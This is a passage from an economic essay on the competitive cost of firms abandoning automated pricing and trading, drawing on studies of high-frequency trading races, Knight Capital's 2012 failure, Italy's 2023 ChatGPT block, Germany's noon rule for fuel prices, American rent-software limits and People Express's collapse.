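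A firm that prices manually is also safer when its rivals have little room for extra customers. A building with five empty apartments can take at most five tenants from the building next door, however well its software sets the rent, and an Airbnb host with one spare room can take even fewer guests. By contrast, an Amazon seller with a full warehouse can take every order for a product that day, so a seller that changes its prices more slowly may get none. Landlords and hosts who return to manual pricing are therefore less likely to lose most of their customers quickly, though they could misjudge the market and leave rooms empty.

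Firms that don't use pricing software may even have an advantage if they can undercut rivals whose software is meant to keep prices high. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but the researchers found only limited evidence that prices rose as a result. Adopting the algorithm alone was risky in this market. Some participants deliberately undercut its prices, and others kept overriding its decisions, which made further adoption less attractive.

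The number of rivals probably matters too, but the evidence on larger areas is thin. In German areas with two or three stations, a single station without software was enough to stop the others' margins from rising. Larger areas seem to be different. Of the 3,323 adopters in the 2020 draft, only about 200 were in two-station areas where both stations had adopted, too few to account for much of the average gain in margins. Many adopters in larger areas must therefore have raised their margins while some of their neighbours still priced by hand. Those neighbours might have shared in the higher prices or lost customers. It is unclear which, because the draft's estimate for stations without software covers only two-station areas.

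## Automated trading and the cost of being slower

A share dealer that leaves an old price on an exchange for a thousandth of a second can lose money on every share it has offered, because other firms run programs that look for out-of-date prices and trade on them at once. Delay matters much less to a filling station, which sells slightly too much or too little fuel if the price on its sign is an hour old. So if going back to human decisions would be ruinous in any market, it should be ruinous in share trading.

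The dealers most exposed to this are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share throughout the day and earn money from the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a share is worth $50.00. The market maker offers to buy 100 shares at $49.98 and to sell 100 at $50.02, so it earns 2 cents a share, or $2, each time an ordinary investor trades 100 shares. Then the price of stock-index futures jumps in Chicago, and everyone who follows it can work out that the share is now worth $50.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $50.02. If another firm's order to buy arrives first, the market maker sells 100 shares for 8 cents less than they are worth and loses $8, which is as much as it earns from four ordinary trades.

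Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it. The sniper profits because exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, not because it knows something the market maker doesn't. Even if a dozen firms react to the same news with identical equipment, one of them comes first.

### A race that no firm can leave alone

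Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model a market in which several equally fast firms can either quote prices or wait to snipe the firm that does. Both roles must pay equally well, or firms would switch from one to the other. Let *h* be half the spread, *I* the number of investors' trades in a day, *J* the number of times news moves the price, and *D* the size of each move. The two roles pay the same when

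*I* × *h* = *J* × (*D* − *h*).

The left side is what investors pay the market maker, and the right side is the total prize in the races. With 400 investors' trades of 100 shares and 100 price moves of 10 cents, *h* is 2 cents and both sides come to $800 a day. If there are five firms, each wins a fifth of the races. The market maker collects $800 from investors and loses $640 in the 80 races where it fails to cancel in time, leaving $160. Each of the four snipers wins 20 races worth $8 each, which is also $160.

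Now suppose speed costs each firm $100 a day in cables, radio links and specialised hardware. The table gives one firm's daily profit in dollars.

| | Rivals pay for speed | Rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for speed | 60 | 700 |
| Firm does not | 0 | 160 |

A firm that stops paying while the others continue saves $100 but loses $160 in winnings, so its profit falls from $60 to zero. If all five stopped, they would split the prize as before, and each would keep the $100. The competitive penalty is therefore $160. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the travel agents faced over bidding software, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out.

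The trap changes if new firms can enter, which they will do as long as there is profit to share. In this example, they enter until eight firms spend $100 each and use up the whole $800. Each firm then just covers its costs, so its owners would lose no profit by closing it. Investors still pay $800 a day, all of which the firms spend on the race.

A firm without fast equipment can keep quoting prices. In an extension of the model, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill show that a slow market maker breaks even at the same spread that leaves fast firms indifferent between quoting and sniping. In the example, it collects $800 from investors and loses $800 by losing all 100 races. Breaking even might be tolerable for a program that costs little to run, but it would not cover a human dealer's salary.

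### What the races are worth

Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrive too late, so for years nobody could measure the races properly. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the failed orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of them worked, required the exchange to hand over every message about the shares of 350 large companies for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

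The hundred largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22% of the volume traded in these shares, but the average race was worth only about £2. In about a fifth of races, the price had turned against the winner a second later. The prizes in British shares total about £60m a year. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5bn for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3bn to $8.4bn depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The global figure is a rough guide at best because it rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange.

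These sums are totals for all firms, so a single firm that withdrew would lose only its own part. The three most successful firms won about 55% of the races. If they also took 55% of the money, each earned about £11m a year from racing in British shares, before paying for the equipment. A firm that withdrew would also have to widen its spread or accept more sniping.

Investors who choose shares by their own judgement lose far less. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of the races at about 0.005% of the value traded. A £100m fund that replaces all its shares once a year buys and sells £200m worth, so it loses about £10,000, compared with the £500,000 it collects in fees if it charges clients 0.5%. Such a fund can survive among much faster traders because it holds shares for months or years and does not need to be first.

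Most of these investors delegate some of the work, typically by deciding what to buy and then letting a program split the order into small pieces. They can also lose clients to an automated fund that picks better shares, a risk that the figures on speed don't measure. Still, their example shows that a firm can have people make its most important decisions if it chooses a business in which a delay of a few seconds, or a few days, costs little.

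### Rank matters more than speed

Among the firms that do race, income depends heavily on how a firm's speed ranks against the others', Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) found in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*. They followed 16 high-frequency firms, which trade very quickly on their own account, in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured each firm's speed by its quickest reactions in sending a new order after one of its standing orders had traded. The table gives their estimates of daily trading revenue, adjusted for differences in the firms' trading styles.

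| Firm's speed rank | Daily revenue in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|
| Fastest | 51,000 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 |
| Slower than fifth | 10,900 |

Baron and colleagues found that reaction time had no detectable effect on a firm's earnings once they accounted for its speed rank. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years, so a firm could fall in rank just by keeping its 2010 speed. The fastest firms reached more of the profitable trades but earned no more than others on each krona they traded.

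On these figures, a firm that fell from first place to the back would lose almost four-fifths of its revenue. Baron and colleagues also examined the accounts of five high-frequency firms, whose profits ranged from 27% to 65% of trading revenue. Much of their spending was on fees that vary with the amount traded. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 50, including 35 in such fees. If its revenue and trading both fell by that much, it would take in about 21, pay about 7 in fees and still owe the other 15, a loss of about 1. It could probably return to profit by giving up equipment it no longer needed, but its owners would have lost nearly all their former profit.

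However, that calculation compares different firms, and the slow ones may have been worse at other things too. The Stockholm exchange provided a better test when it began selling faster connections in 2011 and again in 2012. After these upgrades, three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell. Revenue grew in both groups, but it grew less at the firms that fell, which also traded less than before. Seven firms are too few to settle the matter, but researchers can rarely compare a firm's income before and after it falls behind.

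New firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. Yet only about half of the high-frequency firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds. The others may have used their computers to interpret news or the flow of orders instead. The slow firms in this study were still automated, and even a program that takes half a second to respond is faster than most people would be at reading a price and deciding what to do. The Stockholm evidence doesn't cover any firm that went back to human traders.

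### Human dealers and the New York floor

People lost most of the work of trading within about a decade. In the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Aquilina and colleagues, people on trading floors and desks still handled the large majority of financial trades. By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. The number of brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

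Human dealers faced other pressures besides sniping. Early research found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, which human dealers then had to match. In 2001, American exchanges finished switching from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to pricing them in cents, which cut the smallest possible spread from 6.25 cents to 1 cent for humans and software alike. Most of the dealers who disappeared had also not adopted automated trading. Their disappearance is strong evidence that a person could not compete as a market maker in heavily traded shares, but it does not show how much was due to the advantage of software and how much to the other changes.

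The New York Stock Exchange, the last American stock exchange with a trading floor, closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and began to reopen it on 26 May. Electronic trading, which had made up about 80% of the exchange's volume, continued. Its designated market makers, the firms responsible for keeping trading in particular shares orderly, worked remotely, but floor brokers could not trade at all.

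In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025) used the closure to measure what these people still contributed. They compared shares on the New York exchange with similar ones on the fully electronic Nasdaq, before and after the floor shut. Spreads widened in New York relative to Nasdaq. Pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), an account of the study by the University at Buffalo, one of the researchers' universities. To look for the reason, the researchers also used two partial reopenings, which differed in who could return. They suggest that people who meet in person pass on information that algorithms lack. Clients can also give a broker some freedom to decide when and how to trade.

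Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found the opposite in the closing auction, which sets each share's official closing price. Before the auction, the exchange publishes a running estimate of that price. While the floor was shut, the estimate's error five minutes before the close fell by about 31% relative to Nasdaq, and it returned to its old level when the floor reopened. Hu and Murphy attribute this to the order deadlines rather than the brokers' skill. Ordinary traders had to submit their orders ten minutes before the close, whereas floor brokers could enter and change theirs until the last ten seconds.

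The two findings are compatible, because brokers may improve prices during the day and still make the auction less predictable by using a privilege that no one else has. The exchange had its own reason to defend the brokers. Hu and Murphy estimate that it earned between $52m and $101m in fees on their special orders in 2018.

A firm taking decisions back from software would be adding people, whereas the closure removed them and left the software running. The closure still suggests that people working alongside algorithms can improve on algorithms alone, so a firm that brought back some human brokers for difficult orders might recover part of their cost. But better prices benefit investors and are not themselves profit for the firm. The exchange does not seem to have lost much business without its floor. Its market share had not dropped significantly by May 2020, according to Lincoln Daily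 News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* At least for the closing auction, customers could not take their trades to another exchange.

### Stopping for minutes

Trading firms switch their algorithms off more often than would be expected if competition had trapped them into automation, though seldom for long. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to a fund's program that sold 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1bn, at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. As prices swung sharply, many firms' systems paused automatically. Some firms then widened their spreads and others stopped quoting prices. With few buyers left, some shares sold for one cent. A five-second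 trading halt ended the fall in the futures market, and firms returned once they had checked their systems.

Each of these firms had a working way to stop trading and could use it without serious harm to its business. So many firms stopped at once that none lost all its customers to rivals, and because the pause lasted only minutes, they kept their staff and systems. The main losses fell on investors whose orders went through at absurd prices, although exchanges later cancelled the worst trades.

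When one business stops and its rivals don't, its customers can switch to them immediately. On 8 July 2015, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) suspended trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) shows that total trading in NYSE-listed shares stayed well within its normal range that day, because other exchanges took up the volume. An exchange isn't a trading firm, but total trading would change just as little if a market maker withdrew from a busy share.

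Failing to stop an automated trading system can cost a firm far more than pausing it. Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, installed new software in the summer of 2012 but missed one of its eight servers, which still held a program abandoned years earlier. On 1 August, customers' orders triggered the old program. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 orders, and lost over $460m, or about $10m a minute. Its staff could not tell which program was at fault, and at one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old program on those as well.

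Knight had the right to stop and good reason to, but did not know how to do it quickly. The kill-switch rules for trading firms address this problem of technical revocability. Outside investors had to rescue Knight within days, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, a high-frequency rival. The merged company kept its algorithms and in 2014 had twice the trading revenue of Virtu, another large high-frequency firm, according to Baron and colleagues. The firm therefore continued automated trading even after it had nearly been destroyed, which is equally consistent with an owner who could not afford to give it up and one who never wanted to.

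### Trading in timed batches

Budish and colleagues propose ending the race by changing how exchanges match orders. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer at $50.02. If it didn't cancel in time, several snipers would compete for the same 100 shares and bid the price up to nearly $50.10, so the market maker would lose almost nothing.

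A faster firm would still have an advantage when news came so close to the end of an interval that only it could react in time. But a lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter in only one ten-thousandth of each interval, so spending more to react faster would rarely pay. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a design of this kind would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues add that market makers would offer more shares at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely.

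Batch auctions would let firms leave the race for speed together, but firms would still have to automate. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so two auctions would pass before a human dealer could cancel an order. Auctions would have to be at least several seconds apart for people to keep up, and investors would have to wait that long for every trade.

The firms that win the races would have to accept the change to batches, and Aquilina and colleagues observe that these firms have a strong incentive to preserve the present system. If only one exchange introduced batches, it might lose the firms' orders to exchanges that still traded continuously, so exchanges may also face a competitive penalty. The rules of the batch matter too. The closing auction in New York is already a batch, but brokers still had an advantage in it because their deadline was later than everyone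 else's.

Shorter intervals may suit some markets better. On Ethereum, a blockchain that processes transactions in a block every twelve seconds, many market makers are formulas that cannot update their prices to reflect outside news until someone trades with them. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites research showing that faster blocks reduce these market makers' losses to arbitrage. The right interval therefore depends on whether the market maker can cancel its quotes during the interval.

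Trading in batches could matter more as firms give trading decisions to AI agents. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026), which discusses markets made up of trading agents, interprets batching as a way to shift competition from speed to price. An agent that runs on a language model needs far longer than a few millionths of a second to consider a trade, so, like a person, it cannot win today's speed races. With longer intervals between batches, it would compete with people on how well it interpreted the news. A firm that stopped using such an agent would lose any advantage the agent had in judgement, which the studies of speed do not measure.

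Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for many years, most recently every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading to bring its system into line with the main foreign exchanges. No other exchange in Taiwan traded the same shares, so it was probably not trying to stop a local rival from taking its orders. The switch came during the pandemic's market turmoil, which makes it hard to tell from trading costs before and after whether investors gained. But a person watching a single share used to have a few seconds to cancel an order when news arrived, and now competes with machines from the first instant.

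## When withdrawal was forced on many firms at once

A firm that chooses to give up automated decisions probably expects to cope without them, so its experience is a poor guide to firms that would find stopping harder. Forced withdrawals avoid this problem because well-prepared and badly prepared firms lose automation on the same day, such as when a regulator blocks a program or a supplier's system breaks down. Researchers can then compare these firms with similar ones that kept it.

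A ban usually stops a firm's rivals too, so withdrawing can't put the firm at a competitive disadvantage. The most informative bans are therefore those that don't apply to all of a firm's rivals.

| Case | What firms lost | Rivals who could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | One AI service, for four weeks | Firms abroad, and Italians who got round the block |
| Germany's noon rule for fuel prices, 2026 | The freedom to raise prices more than once a day | None within Germany |
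| American limits on rent-setting software, from 2024 | Mainly other landlords' private data | Landlords in places without a ban |
| Breakdown at CDK Global, 2024 | The software that runs a car dealership, for about two weeks | Dealers with a different supplier |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy because the country's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order came without warning, so firms could not prepare, and its timing was unrelated to how useful they found the service. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training.

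In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the share prices of 228 Italian companies during those four weeks. They counted a company as exposed if it was in an industry, such as professional services, where ChatGPT could do or speed up many tasks. They matched each company with one of similar size and profitability in the same industry elsewhere in Europe. Shares in exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, after subtracting the same difference among the matched companies.

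About half of this 9% is a gain that the Italian companies missed. Elsewhere in Europe, shares of exposed companies beat those of other companies by 4.7% over the period, as investors grew keener on AI. In Italy, by the same estimates, shares of exposed companies trailed the others by about 4%.

Four weeks without ChatGPT could not have cost these companies 9% of their value. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, a month's profit is about 0.6% of its value, and a 9% fall equals about 16 months of profit. Either investors expected the trouble to last, or something else depressed these shares. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about future regulation may be why.

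The main measure of exposure also describes what ChatGPT could do in an industry, not whether a particular company used it. Some exposed companies sold AI products. Shares in Expert.ai, which had just launched a text-analysis platform that included GPT, fell about 8% on the day of the announcement. Its investors may have been worried about lost sales rather than the cost of taking decisions back from AI.

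Small companies did 7.1% worse than large ones, and young companies 6.8% worse than old ones, again relative to their matches abroad. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. Bertomeu and colleagues think ChatGPT had given small firms cheap access to skills that large firms already had in-house, so the block protected the large ones. If so, firms can fall behind domestic rivals even when all of them give up the same tool. Such a loss would hurt a small firm as much as a competitive penalty would, although it isn't one in the sense used here because the rivals withdrew too.

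The 9% figure comes from a working paper. The version published in a journal two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is about financial analysts, and the share-price result does not appear in its abstract. The 9% is better treated as an early estimate of investors' fears than as an established cost of losing the software.

### Analysts and programmers without ChatGPT

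The evidence on analysts comes closer to testing the competitive penalty, because analysts in Italy lost ChatGPT while analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies kept it. News about a company affects both groups equally, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the block.

In the working paper's sample of 177 analysts, the likelihood that analysts in Italy issued a forecast for a given company in the month fell by 10.9% relative to foreign competitors. The 2025 version adds that forecasts became less accurate and that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block, judging by software that detects AI-written text. The effects were stronger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing.

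The analysts therefore produced less while their rivals carried on. To measure the competitive penalty, a researcher would need to know whether the Italian analysts' employers lost trading commissions or research contracts to foreign firms. The four-week block was probably too short to show this, because an investment fund is unlikely to change its broker over one month of reduced output.

Programmers show no comparable loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. For each working day, they recorded whether each user had produced anything, such as new code or a fix for a reported bug. In the first two working days after the block, users in Italy became about 5% more likely to produce something, relative to users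 in the other countries.

The whole increase came from people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky class as less experienced. Their likelihood of producing something rose by 10%. They may have been losing time on faulty ChatGPT code that they could not easily correct, or the chatbot may just have distracted them. The benefit of losing access to ChatGPT shrank over the following days.

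Experienced users' overall output did not change much. Based on estimates covering four working days on each side of the block, their likelihood of producing anything probably fell by no more than about 4%. But they resolved fewer reported faults and requests. They normally resolved one on about 2% of days, and the block reduced this by roughly 0.4 percentage points, so about a fifth of this routine work may have gone undone.

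These results are compatible with the fall in share prices, because share prices reflected investors' guesses about years of profit, while the GitHub data cover a few days of work. Freelance programmers could also evade the block more easily than the staff of a listed company. Searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy after the block, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many employers forbid both on company computers. Because the block could be evaded, Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower limit on the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

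An earlier version of their study had a different result. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, it found a brief effect on programmers' output, followed by a recovery within days. The result evidently depends on what counts as output. Neither version measures firms' income.

Italy's experience is even weaker evidence about a firm that wants to leave automation after ten years. ChatGPT had been public for four months when the block began. Its users had done their jobs without it the previous autumn, and no firm had had time to dismiss a department and lose the knowledge of how to do its work. ChatGPT was also much worse at programming than the systems firms use now. The block tested a short pause in using an unreliable assistant, when the switching cost was close to zero.

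### One price rise a day

Germany's noon rule restricted pricing software but did not ban it. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), since 1 April 2026 petrol stations may raise their prices only once per calendar day, at noon. The rule also applies to companies that dictate their stations' prices. Stations may still cut prices at any time, and they may use any software to set the noon price and decide when to lower it.

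Before the rule, stations often changed prices more than 20 times a day, and prices rose and fell in seven or eight cycles a day. After it, they followed a single daily cycle, with a peak just after noon and the lowest prices in the late morning. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) documents this change using price reports from about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before the rule and the two weeks after it.

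Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The estimated rise for diesel was 2 to 3 cents, but diesel prices were so erratic that the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 3 cents to a rise of 7. The rule may therefore have raised diesel margins as much as petrol margins, or not at all.

The law applied to every station on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. They assumed that margins would otherwise have continued on their previous path. This is a strong assumption for April 2026, because the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices since the end of February and Easter fell in the first week of the rule, when the estimated effect on petrol peaked at about 8 cents. They subtracted wholesale prices and controlled for holidays, which deals with part of this problem. The jump in petrol margins also began immediately on 1 April, after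 two fairly steady weeks, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the study, described a likely mechanism in evidence to the Bundestag. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, so the cut also reduces its margin overnight. Under the old system, the station could try a lower price for an hour and then raise it again. The rule made price cuts riskier, but rivals' software could still match them at once. Haucap suggested moving the permitted increase from noon to the evening.

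Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and Jung and colleagues describe the research on its effect on average prices as inconclusive. Austria's price-comparison service shows drivers only the cheapest half of stations, so stations compete to be listed. Germany copied the limit on price rises but still lists every station.

### What happened after April

Later evaluations did not find the lower prices the German government had hoped for. The government's first assessment, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* in June, found that stations had cut their price changes to six or seven a day, but that fuel had probably not become cheaper. In September, when the upper house of parliament considered abolishing the rule, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reached the same conclusion about prices. The motorists' club ADAC also wanted the rule abolished, according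 to dpa-AFX's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026).

The gap between the day's highest and lowest prices grew from about 6 cents a litre in March to 21 or 22 cents for petrol and 26 to 28 cents for diesel by June, according to price-comparison app figures published in auto motor und sport's *Sonst droht Mega-Mehrpreis* (2026). A driver could then save about €13 on a 50-litre tank of diesel by filling up just before noon instead of just after.

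This makes it harder to infer profits from the rise in margins, because Jung and colleagues had the stations' prices but not their sales. If many drivers switched to the cheap hours before noon, the margin per litre sold rose by less than the daily average suggests. The study's figures also end in mid-April, and margins may have changed since.

The owners' opinions are a further reason for caution. Small and independent chains had the largest estimated rise in petrol margins, about 0.8 cents more than the big brands. Yet just over two thirds of the independent stations surveyed by their trade association wanted the rule abolished, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026). If the rule had simply made them richer, they would have had reason to defend it, as the pharmacies in the earlier example would defend their pricing software. They may have lost sales, or the gain may have faded.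 Many also reported practical problems following the rule.

Nearly a fifth of German petrol stations appear to have broken the new pricing rule. An analysis described in dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations raised prices outside the permitted time between 1 April and 11 May. They did so about 17,000 times in total, or roughly once a week each. The analysis excluded the hour around noon because reports of price changes can arrive early or late. The stations' trade association blamed slow tills and data connections rather than deliberate violations.

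The rule was easy to check because stations already had to report every price change. A ban on pricing software would be much harder to enforce. Researchers studying the software's adoption in Germany had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in their pricing, and a station could hide its use of the software by changing prices less often. Regulators can limit what software does to prices more easily than they can establish whether a person or a program set them.

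Germany's next planned intervention would cap pump prices from January 2027 at the cost of the fuel plus a fixed margin, whether a person or software sets them, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Verhandlungen in der Koalition* (2026). Stations would still be free to automate their pricing, but they could gain less from it, because software that makes money by keeping prices high would be worth less to a station already charging the maximum.

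### Rent software without rivals' data

American restrictions on rent-setting software mostly concern the data used to recommend rents. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2024. It bars landlords from using software that sets or recommends rents based on other landlords' private data, and bars companies from selling such software for use in the city. Philadelphia and several other cities adopted similar bans. In 2025, New York became the first state to restrict the software, with a law whose wording also covers software that pools landlords' public data.

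In November 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement of its antitrust lawsuit against RealPage. RealPage would have to stop using competing landlords' private data to calculate rents. It could still train its models on such data if the data were at least a year old, but the models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. It would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts. A separate settlement with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, bars the company from using any vendor's software that relies on rivals' sensitive data.

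A landlord can comply with the RealPage settlement and still let a program set every rent. The program can use the building's own vacancies, its lease end dates and the rents that competitors advertise. Keeping a modified version of the software or buying a different product was therefore an obvious alternative to human pricing. The restrictions most resemble the Australian fuel case, in which one retailer lost its feed of rivals' prices while the others kept theirs, but the settlement restricts the data available to all of RealPage's customers at once.

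Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that rents are about 4% higher where every landlord uses the software. Landlords might lose the most if sharing private data caused the whole difference. In that case, a landlord with 95 apartments let at $2,000 a month would lose about $7,300 of the $190,000 in monthly rent. If the building had been making $38,000 a month after all its costs, its profit would fall by almost a fifth. That loss would be serious, but it would not be a competitive penalty, because the landlord next door would lose the same advantage.

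The true loss could be much smaller, because part of the 4% may come from better demand forecasts, which the landlord would keep. After a city ban, researchers could measure the loss by comparing the rents and vacancies of similar buildings on either side of the city boundary, where landlords compete for some of the same tenants under different rules. They would also have to check what landlords inside the city used instead. If most of them switched vendors, the comparison would measure the value of the data, not of automation.

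A new vendor may also have its own reasons to keep rents up. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that companies selling pricing tools to online shops gain when their customers avoid price wars, because profitable customers keep subscribing. Vendors in housing have the same incentive, and one without private data could still steer landlords towards high rents through its default settings and advice.

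### When one supplier's software fails

Testing the competitive penalty requires some firms to lose their software while their rivals keep theirs, and a breakdown can cause this. In June 2024, a cyberattack led CDK Global to shut down the systems that about 15,000 North American car dealers used to arrange sales, order parts and book repairs. Most of the systems stayed down for about two weeks. CDK's customers wrote contracts by hand, while dealers who used another supplier worked normally.

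The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the affected dealers lost about $1bn. That sum includes lost sales, extra staff time and interest on unsold cars, so rivals can have gained only part of it. Some customers also waited and bought from the same dealer in July. To find the competitive penalty, a researcher would have to count the buyers who went to a dealer with working software and never returned.

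CDK's systems kept records more than they made decisions, so dealers had not delegated much judgement and did not need to relearn it. The outage mainly slowed their work. Dealers would find it harder to cope with losing an AI system that chose prices and ordered cars, particularly if they no longer employed anyone who had done that work. Even then, managers could postpone large orders until the system returned.

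### Rivals abroad, evasion and competition law

A rule that makes every rival withdraw removes the competitive penalty for withdrawing, but none of these cases went that far. Italian firms could switch to other tools, German stations kept their software, and American landlords could keep theirs in a modified form. The cases show that governments can take an automated service, or some of its powers, away from thousands of firms without causing an obvious collapse. They don't show how those firms would do if people had to make all the decisions again.

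A real collective withdrawal would work best where all the competitors are under the same law. Petrol stations in Hanover and apartment buildings in Philadelphia have no foreign competitors, but an Italian analyst competes with analysts in London and Paris. A government could protect domestic firms at home by extending its rule to foreign companies that sell to its residents, but it could not protect those firms' exports this way. An Italian manufacturer that had to quote prices by hand would still face automated rivals when it bid for a contract in Brazil.

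Firms that obey a ban can still lose business to domestic rivals that evade it. Suppose a law banned the bidding software of the two travel agents in the earlier example. If both obeyed, each would earn $10m a year. If one secretly kept the software, it would earn $12m and the honest one would earn $5m. If inspectors caught one cheat in four each year, a fine would have to exceed $8m to make cheating unprofitable. If they caught one in twenty, it would have to exceed $40m, which is four times what an agent earns in a year when both obey. An agent bankrupted by such a fine could not pay it.

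Governments need to watch fewer firms if they act against the vendor, as Italy did. The authority could threaten OpenAI with a fine of up to €20m or 4% of its worldwide sales, without having to inspect any offices. This works less well when users can reach the service through another country or run a similar model on their own computers. It also doesn't affect software that firms write themselves, so large firms with their own programmers might keep an advantage that small ones had lost.

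Private agreements would avoid the need for a law, but competition authorities have good reason to distrust them. If German petrol stations had agreed among themselves to raise prices only at noon, the authorities would probably have treated it as an illegal restraint on competition. Margins rose after the government imposed the same rule, which suggests that the authorities would have been right.

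Firms also have little reason to propose an agreement that would help their customers at their own expense, such as one between the two pharmacies to give up their pricing software. The travel agents would gain from an agreement to stop automated bidding, but only by paying the search engine less for adverts, which a court might see as a buyers' cartel. An agreement is easier to defend if it saves money that firms would otherwise waste, such as spending on ever-faster trading equipment. In that case, though, an exchange could achieve the same result by using batch auctions, without any agreement among its members.

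## People Express and airline yield management

People Express, a low-fare American airline that grew quickly for four years and collapsed within the next two, is the best-known example of a firm competing without software its rivals had. Laws and breakdowns that take software away from a whole industry provide less evidence of how a firm copes in that position, because most of its rivals lose the software too.

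People Express started flying from Newark, New Jersey, in April 1981 with three planes. Congress had deregulated air fares in 1978, and the new airline charged as little as $19 to fly to Buffalo. Passengers paid $3 to check a bag and 50 cents for a cup of coffee. In January 1985, American Airlines introduced its Ultimate Super Saver fares, which competed with People Express's fares but applied to only some seats on each flight. People Express lost heavily, and the holding company Texas Air bought it. On 1 February 1987 it became part of Continental, another Texas Air company, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

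Donald Burr, the founder of People Express, blamed American Airlines for his company's losses. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture quotes him as saying that it had been profitable "from the day we started" until American's fares arrived, and then began "losing $50 million a month". The lecture attributes American's success to yield management, which means using forecasts to decide how many seats to sell at each price. It also quotes American's chief executive, Robert Crandall, who put the extra revenue from yield management at $1.4bn over three years.

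American's own analysts, Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, give the same estimate of $1.4bn over three years in *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992). They expected the system to keep bringing in more than $500m a year. Those three years came after People Express had disappeared, so the $1.4bn does not measure what American gained from competing with it.

Burr's best-known remark has changed in the retelling. *Hard Landing*, a book about the airline industry quoted by the forum user Big Slick in *1985*, describes Burr reading about American's fares in a newspaper and shouting, "If we don't invent a way to deal with this, we're history!" Donovan's article on airline pricing replaces "this" with "(yield management)". The change makes it seem that Burr blamed the software from the start, when he was reacting to an announcement about fares.

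### How many cheap seats to sell

American wanted to match a very low fare without offering it to passengers who would have paid far more. Airlines had faced this problem since the early 1970s, when BOAC, now British Airways, began selling cheap tickets to people who booked at least 21 days ahead. McGill and van Ryzin's *Revenue Management* explains that an airline that sells too many of these tickets has no room for full-fare passengers who book late, while one that sells too few takes off with empty seats.

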